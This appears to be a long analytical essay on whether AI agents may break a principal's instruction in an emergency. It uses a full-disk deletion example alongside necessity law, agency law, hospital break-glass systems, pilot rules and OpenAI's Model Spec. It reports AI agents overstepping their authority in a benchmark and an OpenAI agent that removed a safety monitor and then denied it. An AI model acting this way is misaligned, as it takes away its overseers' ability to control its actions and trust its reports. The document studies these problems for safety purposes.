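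A famous attempt to weigh harms in this way ended in a murder conviction. In 1884 the yacht *Mignonette* sank in the Atlantic, leaving three men and a 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker, in an open boat. After almost three weeks, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens killed Parker, who was ill, and the three men ate him. A ship rescued them four days later. In *R v Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge rejected the argument that killing one person was justified because it saved three. "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" he asked, and he objected to leaving the decision to the person who would benefit from it. An AI agent trained to finish tasks has a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because deleting the exports keeps its own job running.

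An actor who caused the emergency may still be liable for the harm done in responding to it. In Morawetz's example, a driver knowingly takes out a car with defective brakes and then swerves into a shop window to avoid a pedestrian. Swerving was right, but the driver remains liable for reckless damage. The Model Penal Code withdraws the defence from an actor who recklessly or negligently brought about the situation that forced the choice, though only for offences that a person can commit recklessly or negligently. In Canada, people cannot claim immediate peril if they clearly should have foreseen and avoided it. But general wrongdoing does not bar the defence, so the smugglers could raise it although they were on a criminal voyage.

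This test catches an agent that delays its question until its principal is asleep, and one whose own careless logging filled the disk. An agent that made an unrelated mistake earlier in the evening would be in the smugglers' position and could still defend the deletion.

Courts generally refuse the necessity defence to people who want to reopen a political choice that the lawmaker has already made. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), about thirty people had obstructed work at a tax office in Tucson and splashed simulated blood on its counters to protest against American spending in El Salvador. A federal appeals court held that necessity could not excuse breaking one law to protest against another law or policy. It reasoned that Congress had already decided the matter, that the protesters could lobby Congress to change the policy, and that obstructing a tax office was unlikely to stop the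 war.

An agent that deleted the exports because it thought its company kept too much old data would be in the same position as these protesters. The disk emergency is harder to classify. Morawetz notes that courts struggle with euthanasia and medical marijuana because it is unclear whether the legislature had such cases in mind. The instruction "Delete nothing without confirmation" raises a similar problem. It reserves the decision for the principal, which counts against the agent. But if the principal never imagined such an emergency, the agent did not override any decision the principal had made about it.

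Someone also has to bear the burden of proof. Under a Nova Scotia court ruling, an accused person who produces enough evidence to raise the defence is entitled to it unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. This protects people from wrongful punishment. A principal has no comparable reason to give software the benefit of the doubt, and the agent has most of the evidence about what it tried before deleting the files.

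### Justification and excuse

A defence can succeed because the act was right, which lawyers call a justification, or only because it would be unfair to punish the person, which they call an excuse. The Model Penal Code treats necessity as a justification. Duress, where someone commits a crime because of a threat, is an excuse, since the act was wrong but an ordinary person could not be expected to have resisted.

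Most of the judges in the smugglers' case, *Perka v The Queen*, put necessity in the same category as duress. Justice Dickson wrote that the act remains wrong but the law excuses it because it was "realistically unavoidable". He based this on human weakness, writing that when instinct overwhelmingly drives a person to disobey, "Praise is indeed not bestowed, but pardon is". Justice Wilson, who wrote separately, thought that necessity could also be a justification, but only for someone carrying out a duty recognised by law. *Necessity as a Justification* points out that both judges drew on work by the American scholar George Fletcher. In a later case about duress, the Supreme Court of Canada also treated both defences as excuses.

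Dickson's reasoning does little to excuse an AI agent. The law makes allowances for panic and hunger because people cannot rid themselves of either. If an agent gives way to a strong tendency to complete its task, its developer will want to remove the tendency and has no reason to pardon the agent, so the agent has to show that the deletion was right.

Morawetz explains that a person who helps with a justified act shares in the justification, whereas an excuse is personal and a helper may still be guilty. Suppose the disk agent lacks the technical access to delete the exports and asks a second agent to do it. The second agent may help if the deletion is justified but should refuse if it is only excusable. Justification also extends to copies of the agent. Thousands of companies may run the same model, and a principal who accepts that the deletion was right also accepts that every copy should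 do the same in the same circumstances, whereas a human employee's good excuse sets no such policy.

Someone who was justified in causing damage may still have to pay for it. The Model Penal Code leaves civil claims intact, so the owner of a house that someone rightly demolished to stop a fire may still be able to sue. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged it. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay. Similarly, a company might accept its AI agent's reasons for deleting a colleague's exports and still pay to reconstruct them.

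### Breaking the law in the open

The necessity defence allows for emergencies within the law. In 2003, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed that officials should sometimes act outside it. He wrote that states usually respond to terrorism and other violent crises either by keeping their ordinary rules and hoping they suffice, or by adapting the legal system to allow exceptional measures. Gross thought that neither was always adequate. Under his *extra-legal measures model*, an official may break the law if they believe it necessary to protect the public from a calamity, but must then openly admit it.

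The public then decides what to do about it, directly or through its representatives. It may punish the official or order them to pay compensation. It may also approve the act, as a principal can adopt an agent's unauthorised act under the agency-law doctrine of *ratification*. Either way, the rule stays the same. Gross argued that this could preserve respect for the law better than an exception would, because the public has to confront what was done in its name and nobody pretends that the emergency measure was ordinary law.

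The official cannot know in advance which way the decision will go, and Gross counted this as a strength. The uncertainty makes breaking the law risky, which discourages officials from doing it lightly. A guaranteed pardon would remove that deterrent.

In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Abraham Lincoln similarly enlarged the army and navy without the authority to do so, while Congress was not sitting. When Congress met in July, he described what he had done and asked for its approval, which it gave in August. But such a review can be weighted towards approval. By August the country was at war, and rejecting the measures would have meant disbanding troops it needed.

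Gross's model gives the public a process for judging whether a ruler has misused power, which Locke's account of prerogative lacked. Locke concluded that the people might have no judge on earth and could only "appeal to heaven", by which he meant resistance. An AI agent's principal is in a better position still, because a single person or company can read the agent's report soon afterwards and reject it.

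But the people who approve a deviation are not always the people it harmed. A frightened majority may forgive an official for mistreating a minority. A manager who is relieved about the orders may approve the deletion even though the exports belonged to another department. A review protects the people harmed only if they have a say in it.

A good result does not prove that the decision was good. If agents in many companies delete exports that are 80 per cent likely to be disposable, one deletion in five will go wrong even if every agent's estimate is accurate. A principal who judges only by results will punish some agents for sound decisions and, more dangerously, approve reckless ones that happened to turn out well. The necessity defence avoids this because it depends on what the actor could reasonably have believed at the time. A separate difficulty is that an agent may not report its beliefs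 honestly.

### Machines that disobey

The guide dog is the everyday model for a disobedient machine. If a blind handler tells the dog to go forward and it sees a car, it stays where it is. Trainers teach this behavior and call it *intelligent disobedience*. A dog that obeyed every command would be dangerous because the handler can't see the traffic.

Reuth Mirsky applies the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). Mirsky objects that most AI systems built to work with people obey instructions rigidly, even when doing so is counterproductive or unsafe. Mirsky sets out a scale of AI agency, considers what disobedience would look like at different levels, and proposes some initial boundaries for it. On this view, an agent that is never allowed to disagree is a poor teammate, because its usefulness comes partly from noticing what its human partner has missed.

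The guide dog example supports a narrower conclusion than it first seems to. The dog disobeys by standing still, which leaves the handler free to work out what is wrong and give another command. In the disk case, doing nothing obeys the instruction, and disobeying it means an irreversible deletion. A closer comparison would be a dog that dragged its handler across the road because it had decided the other pavement was safer. A real guide dog also disobeys in situations its trainers chose and rehearsed, rather than deciding for itself during a walk that one of their rules does not apply.

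A guide dog that refuses an unsafe command is a good precedent for an agent that refuses to send customers a letter because the address list looks wrong. Such a refusal usually causes some delay, and the principal can overrule it. But refusing can also do great damage, as when an agent is told to shut off a leaking pump.

Some commercial guidance goes further and favours action. OpenAI's August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5 includes sample instructions for developers who want their agents to work with less supervision. Under these instructions, the agent should keep going until it has solved the problem. When it is uncertain, it should act on the most reasonable assumption without stopping to confirm it, and document that assumption for the user afterwards.

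This resembles acting and answering for it afterwards. It is practical because a programmer who delegates an hour's work does not want to come back and find that the agent stopped in the second minute to ask a question, and can usually reverse a wrong assumption in a draft. But the sample instructions only tell an agent what to do when its user has not specified something, and a developer who includes them has chosen that policy in advance. They don't allow the agent to override a clear prohibition.

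The same guide also advised developers to have agents stop and ask at a much lower level of uncertainty before a risky action, such as making a payment or deleting a file, than before a low-risk one, such as running a search or looking through files for a word. An agent following this advice would pick a sensible name for a report without asking, but it would stop and ask before deleting the old exports, even if nobody had told it to keep them.

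### A defence is not a permission

A principal who accepts the agent's explanation for clearing the disk has not necessarily given it permission to do the same next time, or to prepare for it. Israel's Supreme Court had to decide a similar question in a far graver setting.

In the 1990s, interrogators from Israel's General Security Service used physical methods on suspects, including violent shaking and painful positions. The state argued that the necessity defence in the criminal code authorised these methods when interrogators were trying to prevent an attack. Israel's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. State of Israel* (1999). It accepted that a prosecuted interrogator might be able to raise the defence, even if a bomb was set to explode days or weeks later, as long as the danger was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. But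 because the defence concerns one person's response to an unforeseen emergency, it could not serve as a general rule permitting force in future interrogations, which only the legislature could create.

The distinction became harder to maintain as soon as officials started to plan around the defence. The 1999 judgment had itself allowed the attorney general to issue guidelines on when interrogators would not be prosecuted. In *Abu Ghosh* (2017), the Court declined to order a criminal investigation of interrogators whom a convicted Hamas member accused of torture, and accepted that the necessity defence could cover their actions. It reached a similar result in *Tbeish* (2018). The Court also accepted internal guidelines under which interrogators consult senior officials in such cases, because it did not consider consultation to be advance authorisation.

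Critics replied that an interrogator who consults a superior under a written procedure, and expects no prosecution, is no longer improvising. They also objected that *Tbeish* loosened the link to an imminent attack. The 1999 rule formally survived, since the interrogators still had a defence but no authority, yet in practice the defence had begun to work like a permission the legislature had never given.

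An AI agent could turn an exception into a routine in the same way, but much faster. If it stores a note that its principal accepted one emergency deletion, it may treat the next full disk as routine, and then start deleting exports when the disk isn't even close to full. The 1999 judgment suggests that accepting an explanation should settle only the case at hand, and that the instruction should remain in force until the principal changes it.

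### Rules for actors and rules for judges

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen described the underlying problem in a 1984 article on decision rules and conduct rules. A *conduct rule*, such as "Do not steal", tells people how to behave. A *decision rule* tells officials how to treat people who have misbehaved, such as an instruction to judges not to punish someone who stole under a serious threat.

Dan-Cohen imagined the public in one soundproof room and officials in another. The public hears only the conduct rules, so nobody steals expecting leniency. The officials hear the decision rules, so they can still show mercy to someone who gave in under pressure. Under this arrangement, which he called *acoustic separation*, the law can be strict with people who are deciding what to do and lenient with those who have already acted, without the leniency weakening the rule.

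The *Mignonette* case came close to this. The court ruled that Dudley and Stephens had murdered Parker and sentenced them to death, as the law required. The Crown then reduced the sentence to six months in prison, so the two men received mercy while the rule for other sailors stayed firm.

In practice, however, the public can find out what officials decide. Newspapers reported the six months as well as the death sentence. Once people learn how officials decide, they also learn what they can get away with, and they may act on it. For this reason, Morawetz treats necessity as a rule for courts. Using it as a guide to conduct invites people to misjudge which evil is lesser and to abuse the defence, whereas a court judging them afterwards only has to avoid punishing someone who reasonably and sincerely tried to minimise harm. He accepts some risk of abuse because he thinks a law without the defence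 would be unfair and would lose people's respect.

With AI agents, there may be no separation between the conduct rule and the decision rule. A developer could instruct a model never to break a prohibition, and privately tell its graders to be lenient when a deviation turned out well. But if the grades are used to train the model, it will learn from that leniency whether or not anyone tells it about the policy. Each approved deviation makes similar ones more likely. The decision rule then replaces the conduct rule, and the written prohibition no longer describes how the model behaves.

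Anyone who wants the benefits of leniency therefore has to keep the review of a deviation separate from the training signal. A principal can decide that the disk agent acted reasonably, repair the damage and take no further action, without rewarding the model for the deviation. Even then, the leniency will probably affect the agent's later behavior somewhat if the agent remembers the episode or can read the company's incident reports.

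### Answering without punishment

Much of the case for acting first and explaining afterwards depends on the actor having something to lose. Dudley and Stephens faced hanging, and an official in Gross's model risks prison or a ruined career. An AI agent has no money, liberty or reputation of its own in the ordinary sense, and it may not remember the deletion by the time its principal objects.

A simple calculation shows what the threat is meant to achieve. Suppose an actor gains r when the principal accepts a deviation and loses s when the principal rejects it, and suppose the principal accepts exactly those deletions that did no harm. An actor who thinks the exports are disposable with probability p will delete them if

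p × r > (1 − p) × s.

With the values in the disk example, the principal wants a deletion only when p is above 0.75. The actor will have the same threshold if the penalty s is three times r. If the principal discovers only half of the harmful deletions, s has to be six times r to have the same effect. If s is zero, an actor who cares only about r and s will delete the exports at any probability above zero.

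Gross's reliance on uncertainty fails in the same way, because not knowing whether the public will punish you is a deterrent only if punishment would hurt. The argument that people are more careful when they will have to answer for their actions later fails for the same reason. Developers may be able to train an agent to weigh the loss to its principal directly, without any threat of punishment. But its care would then come from its training, and a later review would not make it more careful.

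Other safeguards work even if the agent feels no fear. A principal can still apply the tests of imminence, alternatives, proportion and fault to a report, restore files from a backup, and remove the agent's access to the delete command. Open admission remains essential because it lets the principal take these steps in time. These steps limit the damage from a bad decision and may prevent the next one, but they did not restrain the agent at 02:00.

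Liability can also fall on people. If the company that runs the agent has to pay for the lost exports, as the shipowner had to pay for the dock, someone with money at stake has a reason to be careful. But that person was asleep when the disk filled, so they can only be careful beforehand, by deciding which emergencies the agent may act on and what it may do in them.

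## The case for permission granted in advance for emergencies

The principal who is asleep at 02:00 could have answered the agent's question the previous afternoon, if anyone had raised it. Supporters of standing permission want the principal to decide in advance, with time to think, what counts as an emergency, how far the agent may go and what it must report. Long before computers, people faced the same problem when they sent someone to do business out of reach, and the law of agency contains several answers to it.

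### What the law infers when the principal is out of reach

Section 8.09 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires an agent to act only within its actual authority and to obey the principal's lawful instructions, with no exception for good intentions. But under section 2.02, authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands its principal to want when it decides how to act, so authority can change with the facts, without a new instruction. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent buying groceries just after a bird flu outbreak. Its principal presumably wanted eggs at a sensible price, and the agent now has to weigh paying an inflated price against going without a staple.

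Section 47 of the Restatement (Second), from 1958, dealt with emergencies directly. It gives an agent extra authority if an unforeseen situation arises, the terms of its authority don't provide for it, and contacting the principal is impracticable. The agent may then do what it reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in its charge. The principal can exclude this extra authority by agreement.

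Section 47 resembles the necessity defence, but that defence protects someone who broke a rule. Under section 47, the agent counts as having been authorised all along, on the assumption that the principal would have wanted the loss prevented.

English courts had long applied a similar idea to ships' captains, who could sell cargo or borrow against it in a distant port when a letter to the owner would take months. The courts applied it strictly. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), storms and then a rail strike delayed a load of tomatoes from Jersey, and the railway sold them locally because they were going bad. It lost the case because it could have contacted the owner first but didn't. In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), London dealers were holding furs for a merchant in Bucharest when the German occupation of Romania cut off communication. They sold the furs and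 lost the case. The judge found that the sale was unnecessary, because furs keep well in cold storage, and that the dealers had not acted in good faith.

The disk agent has a better case than the railway if it really tried to reach someone, and a worse one if it could have compressed the exports or moved them to another disk, the equivalent of cold storage. It also matters whose interests the agent is responsible for. An agent hired to keep the order system running can plausibly claim authority to protect the orders, but authority to sacrifice another department's files for them is harder to infer.

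Section 47 also requires that the agent's instructions make no provision for the situation. "Delete nothing without confirmation" covers deletion, but it doesn't mention a full disk or what to do when nobody can confirm. A lawyer could argue that the principal had provided for every deletion or had never considered this one. An agent shouldn't have to resolve that argument in two hours, when the principal could have prevented it with one sentence beforehand.

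### Approval that comes too late

A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, and the law then treats the agent as having had authority from the start. But under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third), ratification does not bind a principal who lacked knowledge of the material facts and was unaware of lacking it. Suppose the agent reports at 09:00 that it "cleared some old files to protect the order system", and the principal replies "fine". If the agent left out that it was only 80 per cent sure nobody needed the files, the principal has not approved the risk the agent took.

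A fully informed principal may still have little choice about whether to ratify. If an agent buys goods without authority and has already promised them to an important customer, the principal may accept the purchase just to keep the customer. Under section 4.02, a principal who ratifies to avoid a loss can still hold the agent responsible. With the exports, the principal may have nothing left to decide by morning, because refusing to ratify a deletion does not bring the files back.

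Permission given in advance avoids both problems, since the principal can still say no and can investigate first. It also gives other people a chance to object. A manager who drafts the permission in the afternoon can ask other departments which files they need.

### An instruction that foresaw the emergency

Some people write instructions specifically for emergencies. In 1979 a car accident in Ontario left Georgette Malette unconscious and bleeding badly. A nurse found a card in her purse identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness. On it, Malette asked that nobody give her blood under any circumstances and stated that she understood the implications. Dr David Shulman concluded that she would die without a transfusion and gave her one. She recovered and sued him for battery.

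The trial judge awarded her $20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Neither court thought Shulman had treated her incompetently, and he may well have saved her life. Doctors may normally treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because they can assume that the patient would consent, but the card removed that assumption. Shulman argued that he could not be sure the card still reflected her wishes, since she might have changed her mind or not been properly informed when she signed it. The court found no evidence for these doubts, and held that an instruction given in advance binds a doctor as much as one given on the spot.

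The case depends on a person's right to control what happens to her own body. A company has no comparable right over its disk space, but the case's reasoning about instructions still applies. An emergency can justify inferring permission when the principal said nothing about it, but it can't override an instruction the principal wrote with that emergency in mind. If the disk agent's instruction had continued "even if the disk fills up and we lose orders", the agent could not have inferred permission to depart from it. The principal might have had a reason the agent couldn't see, such as a court order to preserve the files.

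A principal who prepares for emergencies can therefore forbid as well as permit.

### What a pilot may do

American aviation law gives pilots standing permission in a short rule, 14 CFR 91.3. Under this rule, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft and has final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general operating and flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report.

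If the cabin loses pressure, for example, the pilot can leave an assigned altitude and descend to breathable air without waiting for clearance. A related rule, 14 CFR 91.123, requires a pilot who departs from a controller's clearance to notify air traffic control as soon as possible. The permission lasts only as long as the need for it, so once the aircraft is safe, the pilot can't use it to take a shortcut home.

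The rule doesn't list what counts as an emergency, so the pilot has to judge. This works partly because pilots train for emergencies in simulators, hold licences they can lose, and will usually be on board if the decision turns out badly. It also helps that the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears their appeals, has refused to excuse pilots whose own carelessness created the emergency, and that controllers and radar provide evidence that doesn't depend on the pilot's account.

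This outside evidence makes it tolerable that private pilots have to report only on request. The stricter rule for scheduled airlines, 14 CFR 121.557, requires a written report within ten days of the captain's return to base. An AI agent deleting files at night may be the only witness, so its principal needs a report without having to ask.

Giving an agent the pilot's rule, "In an emergency, deviate as far as necessary", would leave it to decide whether there is an emergency and what is necessary. In practice, this is very close to letting the agent act and explain afterwards, except that the principal has agreed to it in advance.

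### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospital access rules normally limit staff to the records of patients they are treating, but a doctor may urgently need the record of someone who has just arrived unconscious. A *break-glass* system, named after the pane that covers a fire alarm, lets the doctor override the limit. The doctor typically gives a reason, and the system opens the record and logs the access so that someone can check it later.

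Dean Povey set out the underlying idea in *Optimistic Security* (1999). He observed that fixed access rules can't anticipate every legitimate need. A security system could assume that most people who exceed their normal privileges have a good reason, and let them do so within limits. It would then rely on a secure record of what they did to hold them accountable, and on being able to undo the effects.

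Once a curious employee has read a neighbour's diagnosis, nobody can undo that the way an administrator can reverse a wrong database entry, so hospitals have to rely on the audit for much of their protection. Deleting the exports without a backup also fails Povey's test, because a complete record of the deletion would not restore the files.

In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the logs of one such system, a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. In one month, staff used the exception to open more than half of the patient records they opened, and over 40 per cent of users invoked it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that its use was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional.

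They also found that nobody could realistically audit the log for misuse, because it was enormous and most of the reasons in it were uninformative or came from a ready-made list. A staff member who was snooping would have looked much like one preparing for the morning's appointments.

Much of the override traffic evidently came from ordinary work that the rules had failed to cover, and these figures do not show that staff were abusing the system. Where people had given informative reasons, Røstad and Edsberg could use them to work out what the normal rules should have allowed. The hospital had effectively replaced part of its access policy with overrides, and there were so many that they hid any that mattered. An AI agent could give a more fluent reason each time, but its principal would have no more time than the hospital had to check thousands of them.

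### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is the most detailed attempt by a major developer to settle some of these questions in advance for AI. It gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a *root* rule during a conversation. *System* rules come from OpenAI, and developers who build products on its models can change *developer* rules. An explicit instruction from the user overrides a *user* rule, and context alone can override a *guideline*.

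The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) allowed a model to act autonomously only within a scope that it shared with the user. That scope covered which sub-goals the model could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause for approval. The model also had to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If two root rules conflicted, it was to default to inaction. OpenAI's later explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says a model doing agentic work is expected to fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling its side effects.

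OpenAI replaced that version in stages. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the changes for 18 August 2026, which mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own abilities. The revision of 29 October 2026 went much further on oversight and side effects.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, the model now needs "explicit and specific" permission for side effects that burden the user more than the request would naturally imply, or that harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Where it matters, the model should also show the user the trade-offs between cost, speed and quality. Deleting a department's exports during routine maintenance could easily cause both kinds of side effect.

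OpenAI also moved this rule on side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the move, although according to an AI model he consulted, it made no functional difference, given what users could already do. The user level is the more natural one for standing permission, because a principal who wants an agent to accept a particular side effect in an emergency can say so explicitly. "Use your judgement if something goes wrong" would probably not be specific enough.

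A new rule on human oversight is at the root level, so a user can't waive it. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the model must remain corrigible. It must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut it down, and it must obey instructions to pause or stop a task. It may not hide or falsify relevant information, obstruct correction or evade monitoring, directly or indirectly. If it disagrees with an authorised decision, it should object through a proper channel where one exists. The August version already barred models from making it a goal to avoid shutdown, but it had no separate section on cooperating with oversight.

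The same rule applies to an agent that is nearly certain what its principal wants. It should treat its judgement as fallible even when it is confident, and should not put that judgement above the legitimate decisions of the people responsible for governing it. A user could therefore permit the disk agent to delete certain exports, but could not permit it to hide the deletion from those people or to continue after they tell it to stop.

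Other changes rule out likely excuses. Mowshowitz notes new wording against evading a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so the disk agent could not ask a second agent to delete the exports. The model must also treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or test. An agent that suspects the full disk is part of an evaluation should act as though someone will need the exports.

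The October version calls for more than literal obedience. The model should ask for clarification as needed, and check with the user when it expects that they would not endorse a request on reflection. But a passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model can raise a consideration that the user may have overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has made. The disk agent's belief that its principal would approve the deletion is such a prediction.

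In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. 日本時事新聞 reports that ordering the cake immediately and flatly refusing both count as violations. The acceptable response is to ask whether the user intends this as an exception or would like to wait before deciding.

Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations all point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. In the lava cake example, the user is present, a question takes seconds, and nothing terrible happens if the cake arrives late or not at all. A harder example would have a user who can't answer, a serious loss if the model waits, and an irreversible loss if it acts and is wrong.

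A written rule also helps only if the model follows it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### A permission for the disk

The Spec is meant for hundreds of millions of users and can't settle what one company should do about its old exports. The company can. A standing permission for the night shift might read:

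> If you forecast that the order disk will fill before 09:00, start phoning me and the duty manager at once, and keep trying. Before deleting anything, try to make room in any other way you are already allowed to. If the disk is within 20 minutes of filling and neither of us has answered, you may delete files from the exports folder. Delete only files that are more than 90 days old, that nobody has opened in the past 90 days, and that no department has marked to keep. Start with the oldest and stop when there is enough room to last until 09:00. Immediately send both of us a list of the deleted files, your forecast and a record of your calls. Do not use this permission again until one of us renews it. If either of us tells you to stop, stop. In every other case, delete nothing without confirmation.

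Each condition deals with a problem that has already come up. The 20-minute limit leaves time for a five-minute deletion while giving the principal as long as possible to answer. The agent has to start phoning when it makes the forecast, so if it notices the problem at 22:00, it can't wait until everybody is asleep to call. The last sentence makes clear that the principal has considered other emergencies and wants the agent to hold, so the agent can't infer further authority from silence.

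The word "may" also matters, because it allows the agent to delete the exports without requiring it to. Suppose every condition is met, but the agent has read in an email that auditors will collect the exports tomorrow. An agent that reasonably understands its principal's wishes would leave the files alone. Riedl and Desai also point out that a principal's authority never overrides the law, so the permission can't cover records that the company has a legal duty to keep.

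The principal can test this wording before relying on it. In 100 emergencies like the one at 02:00, the agent estimates that the exports would be disposable in 80 on average. Suppose the conditions are met on 60 of these nights, and the exports are disposable on 57 of those, or 95 per cent. Deleting is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 when the conditions are met. On the other 40 nights, the exports are disposable 23 times, or 57.5 per cent of the time, and deleting is worth 0.575 × 10 − 0.425 × 30 = −7.

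| What the agent does | Value on the 60 nights that meet the conditions | Value on the other 40 nights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always deletes | 8 | −7 | 2 |
| Deletes only under the permission | 8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Gets a correct answer in time, every time | 9.5 | 5.75 | 8 |

The agent's estimate of 80 per cent was accurate on average, but it averaged over two very different kinds of night. The permission more than doubles the value of acting because it gives the agent the principal's knowledge of which signs distinguish files that people need from files they don't. A reply at 02:00 would be more informative still, since the principal could consider the particular files. But if the chance of a reply is only one in ten, asking and then holding if none comes is worth 0.8, while asking and then falling back on the permission is worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.12.

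These figures assume that the conditions distinguish the two kinds of night. If the principal picked them carelessly, and files that met them were no more likely to be disposable than any others, the permission would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the value of always deleting. A company can test the conditions by applying them to past exports and asking the departments which of those files they later needed. It could also require a backup. If that reduced the loss from a wrong deletion from 30 to 5, each use of the permission would be worth 9.25 instead of 8.

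### Emergencies that nobody defined

Locke gave rulers a power outside the law because lawmakers can't foresee everything, and the principal in the disk case can't either. One night the exports folder might be nearly empty and the disk might be full of video recordings, which the permission doesn't mention. The agent then has to wait, and the company loses its orders even though everyone would have agreed to delete the recordings.

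A principal could avoid this by writing a broader permission, such as "delete whatever is least valuable". That would cover the recordings, but the agent would again have to judge what is valuable. Broader permissions leave more to the judgement of whoever uses them. The pilot's rule covers almost every emergency in the air and relies heavily on the pilot's judgement. The disk permission covers one emergency, and the agent mainly has to check dates, calls and free space.

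How broad the permission is should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A principal can safely give wide permission for steps that someone can undo, such as pausing a job or moving files to another disk, and allow deletion only under narrow conditions. The agent can then still do something useful in many emergencies that nobody foresaw.

The gaps also shrink with experience. Each urgent question from the agent that goes unanswered is evidence of a missing permission. The principal can review these questions once a month and add clauses for the ones that matter, much as the hospital could have used its override log to repair its access rules. Some losses will occur before anyone writes the clause that would have prevented them. Supporters of standing permission have to accept those losses, and anyone who finds them intolerable has a reason to let the agent act on its own judgement in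 cases that no clause covers.

Another danger is that somebody could set off a published or predictable trigger on purpose. An outsider who can flood the order system with junk could fill the disk and cause the agent to delete files. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's new list of risks has a separate category for manipulation by third parties. The agent should therefore base its forecast on its own measurements of the disk, not on a message claiming an emergency. The principal should also set the limits so that a false alarm does only tolerable damage.

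### Exceptions that become routine

The Norwegian hospital logs are the best evidence for the other main objection, that people start to use an exception whenever the normal rule is inconvenient. This can happen even when an AI agent is diligent and honest. If the permission makes the agent's work easier and nobody objects, the company has little reason to buy a larger disk, and "emergency" deletion becomes the company's usual way of managing storage.

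The disk permission differs from the hospital's in two ways that should help. Hospital staff could use their exception for any record by giving a reason, while the agent must meet conditions that a program can check. The disk permission also expires after one use. If the principal has to renew it each time, someone will notice a second emergency in the same month, and a third should lead to a larger disk or a change in the ordinary rule. Regularly deleting 90-day-old exports might be sensible, but then the company should make it a policy and let the departments comment on it.

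Renewal works only if somebody thinks before renewing. A principal who receives the agent's report every Monday could soon renew the permission as automatically as people click through permission prompts in software. The problem would be much worse for a company with thousands of agents, each with its own permissions. The company could limit the total uses of a permission across all its agents and suspend it for all of them when they exceed the limit. That would sometimes leave an agent without permission in a real emergency, but it would keep emergency permissions from becoming routine without anyone noticing.

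## Can an agent judge when breaking a rule serves its principal?

No set of permissions covers every emergency, so the outcome will sometimes depend on the agent's own judgment of what its principal would want. Asking adds little if that judgment is nearly always right, but if it is often wrong, making the agent wait is worth occasionally losing a night of orders.

In the disk case, the agent must remember the instruction, recognise that it covers the exports, estimate the chance that somebody still needs them, and weigh the harm of a wrong deletion against the lost orders. Agents failed at each of these steps in studies and incidents from 2026, often while doing the rest of the job well.

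### Overreach under ordinary pressure

The broadest measurement is AuthorizationBench, in which Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. They started with 44 real cases from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case, they wrote down the principal's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions went beyond what the principal had allowed. They then varied the setting, stakes and source of pressure to produce 286 tasks.

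In one task, a user asks an agent to find out why some code will not compile and lets it consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account. An agent can complete every task without overstepping, and no technical control blocks the forbidden step, so whether it oversteps depends on its own restraint.

Zhang and colleagues gave the tasks to four models, each at a low and a high reasoning setting and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). This made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The best combination overstepped in 10.5 per cent of its runs and the worst in 26.6 per cent. The overall rate was about the same at the low reasoning setting (19.3 per cent) as at the high one (19.1 per cent). Competence at the tasks made no difference either. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each finished about 95 per cent of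 their tasks, yet one had the lowest rate of overreach and the other the highest.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the pressure on the agent to overstep. One version had a malicious message planted in the agent's materials, while the other had an ordinary pressure, such as an approved procedure with more steps than a forbidden shortcut, or an urgent item next to the ones the agent was supposed to handle. Agents overstepped in 17.6 per cent of runs with the malicious message and 23.5 per cent with ordinary pressure. Zhang and colleagues suggest that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. The full disk is also an ordinary pressure, because nobody is attacking the agent and phoning people who are asleep is slower than deleting files.

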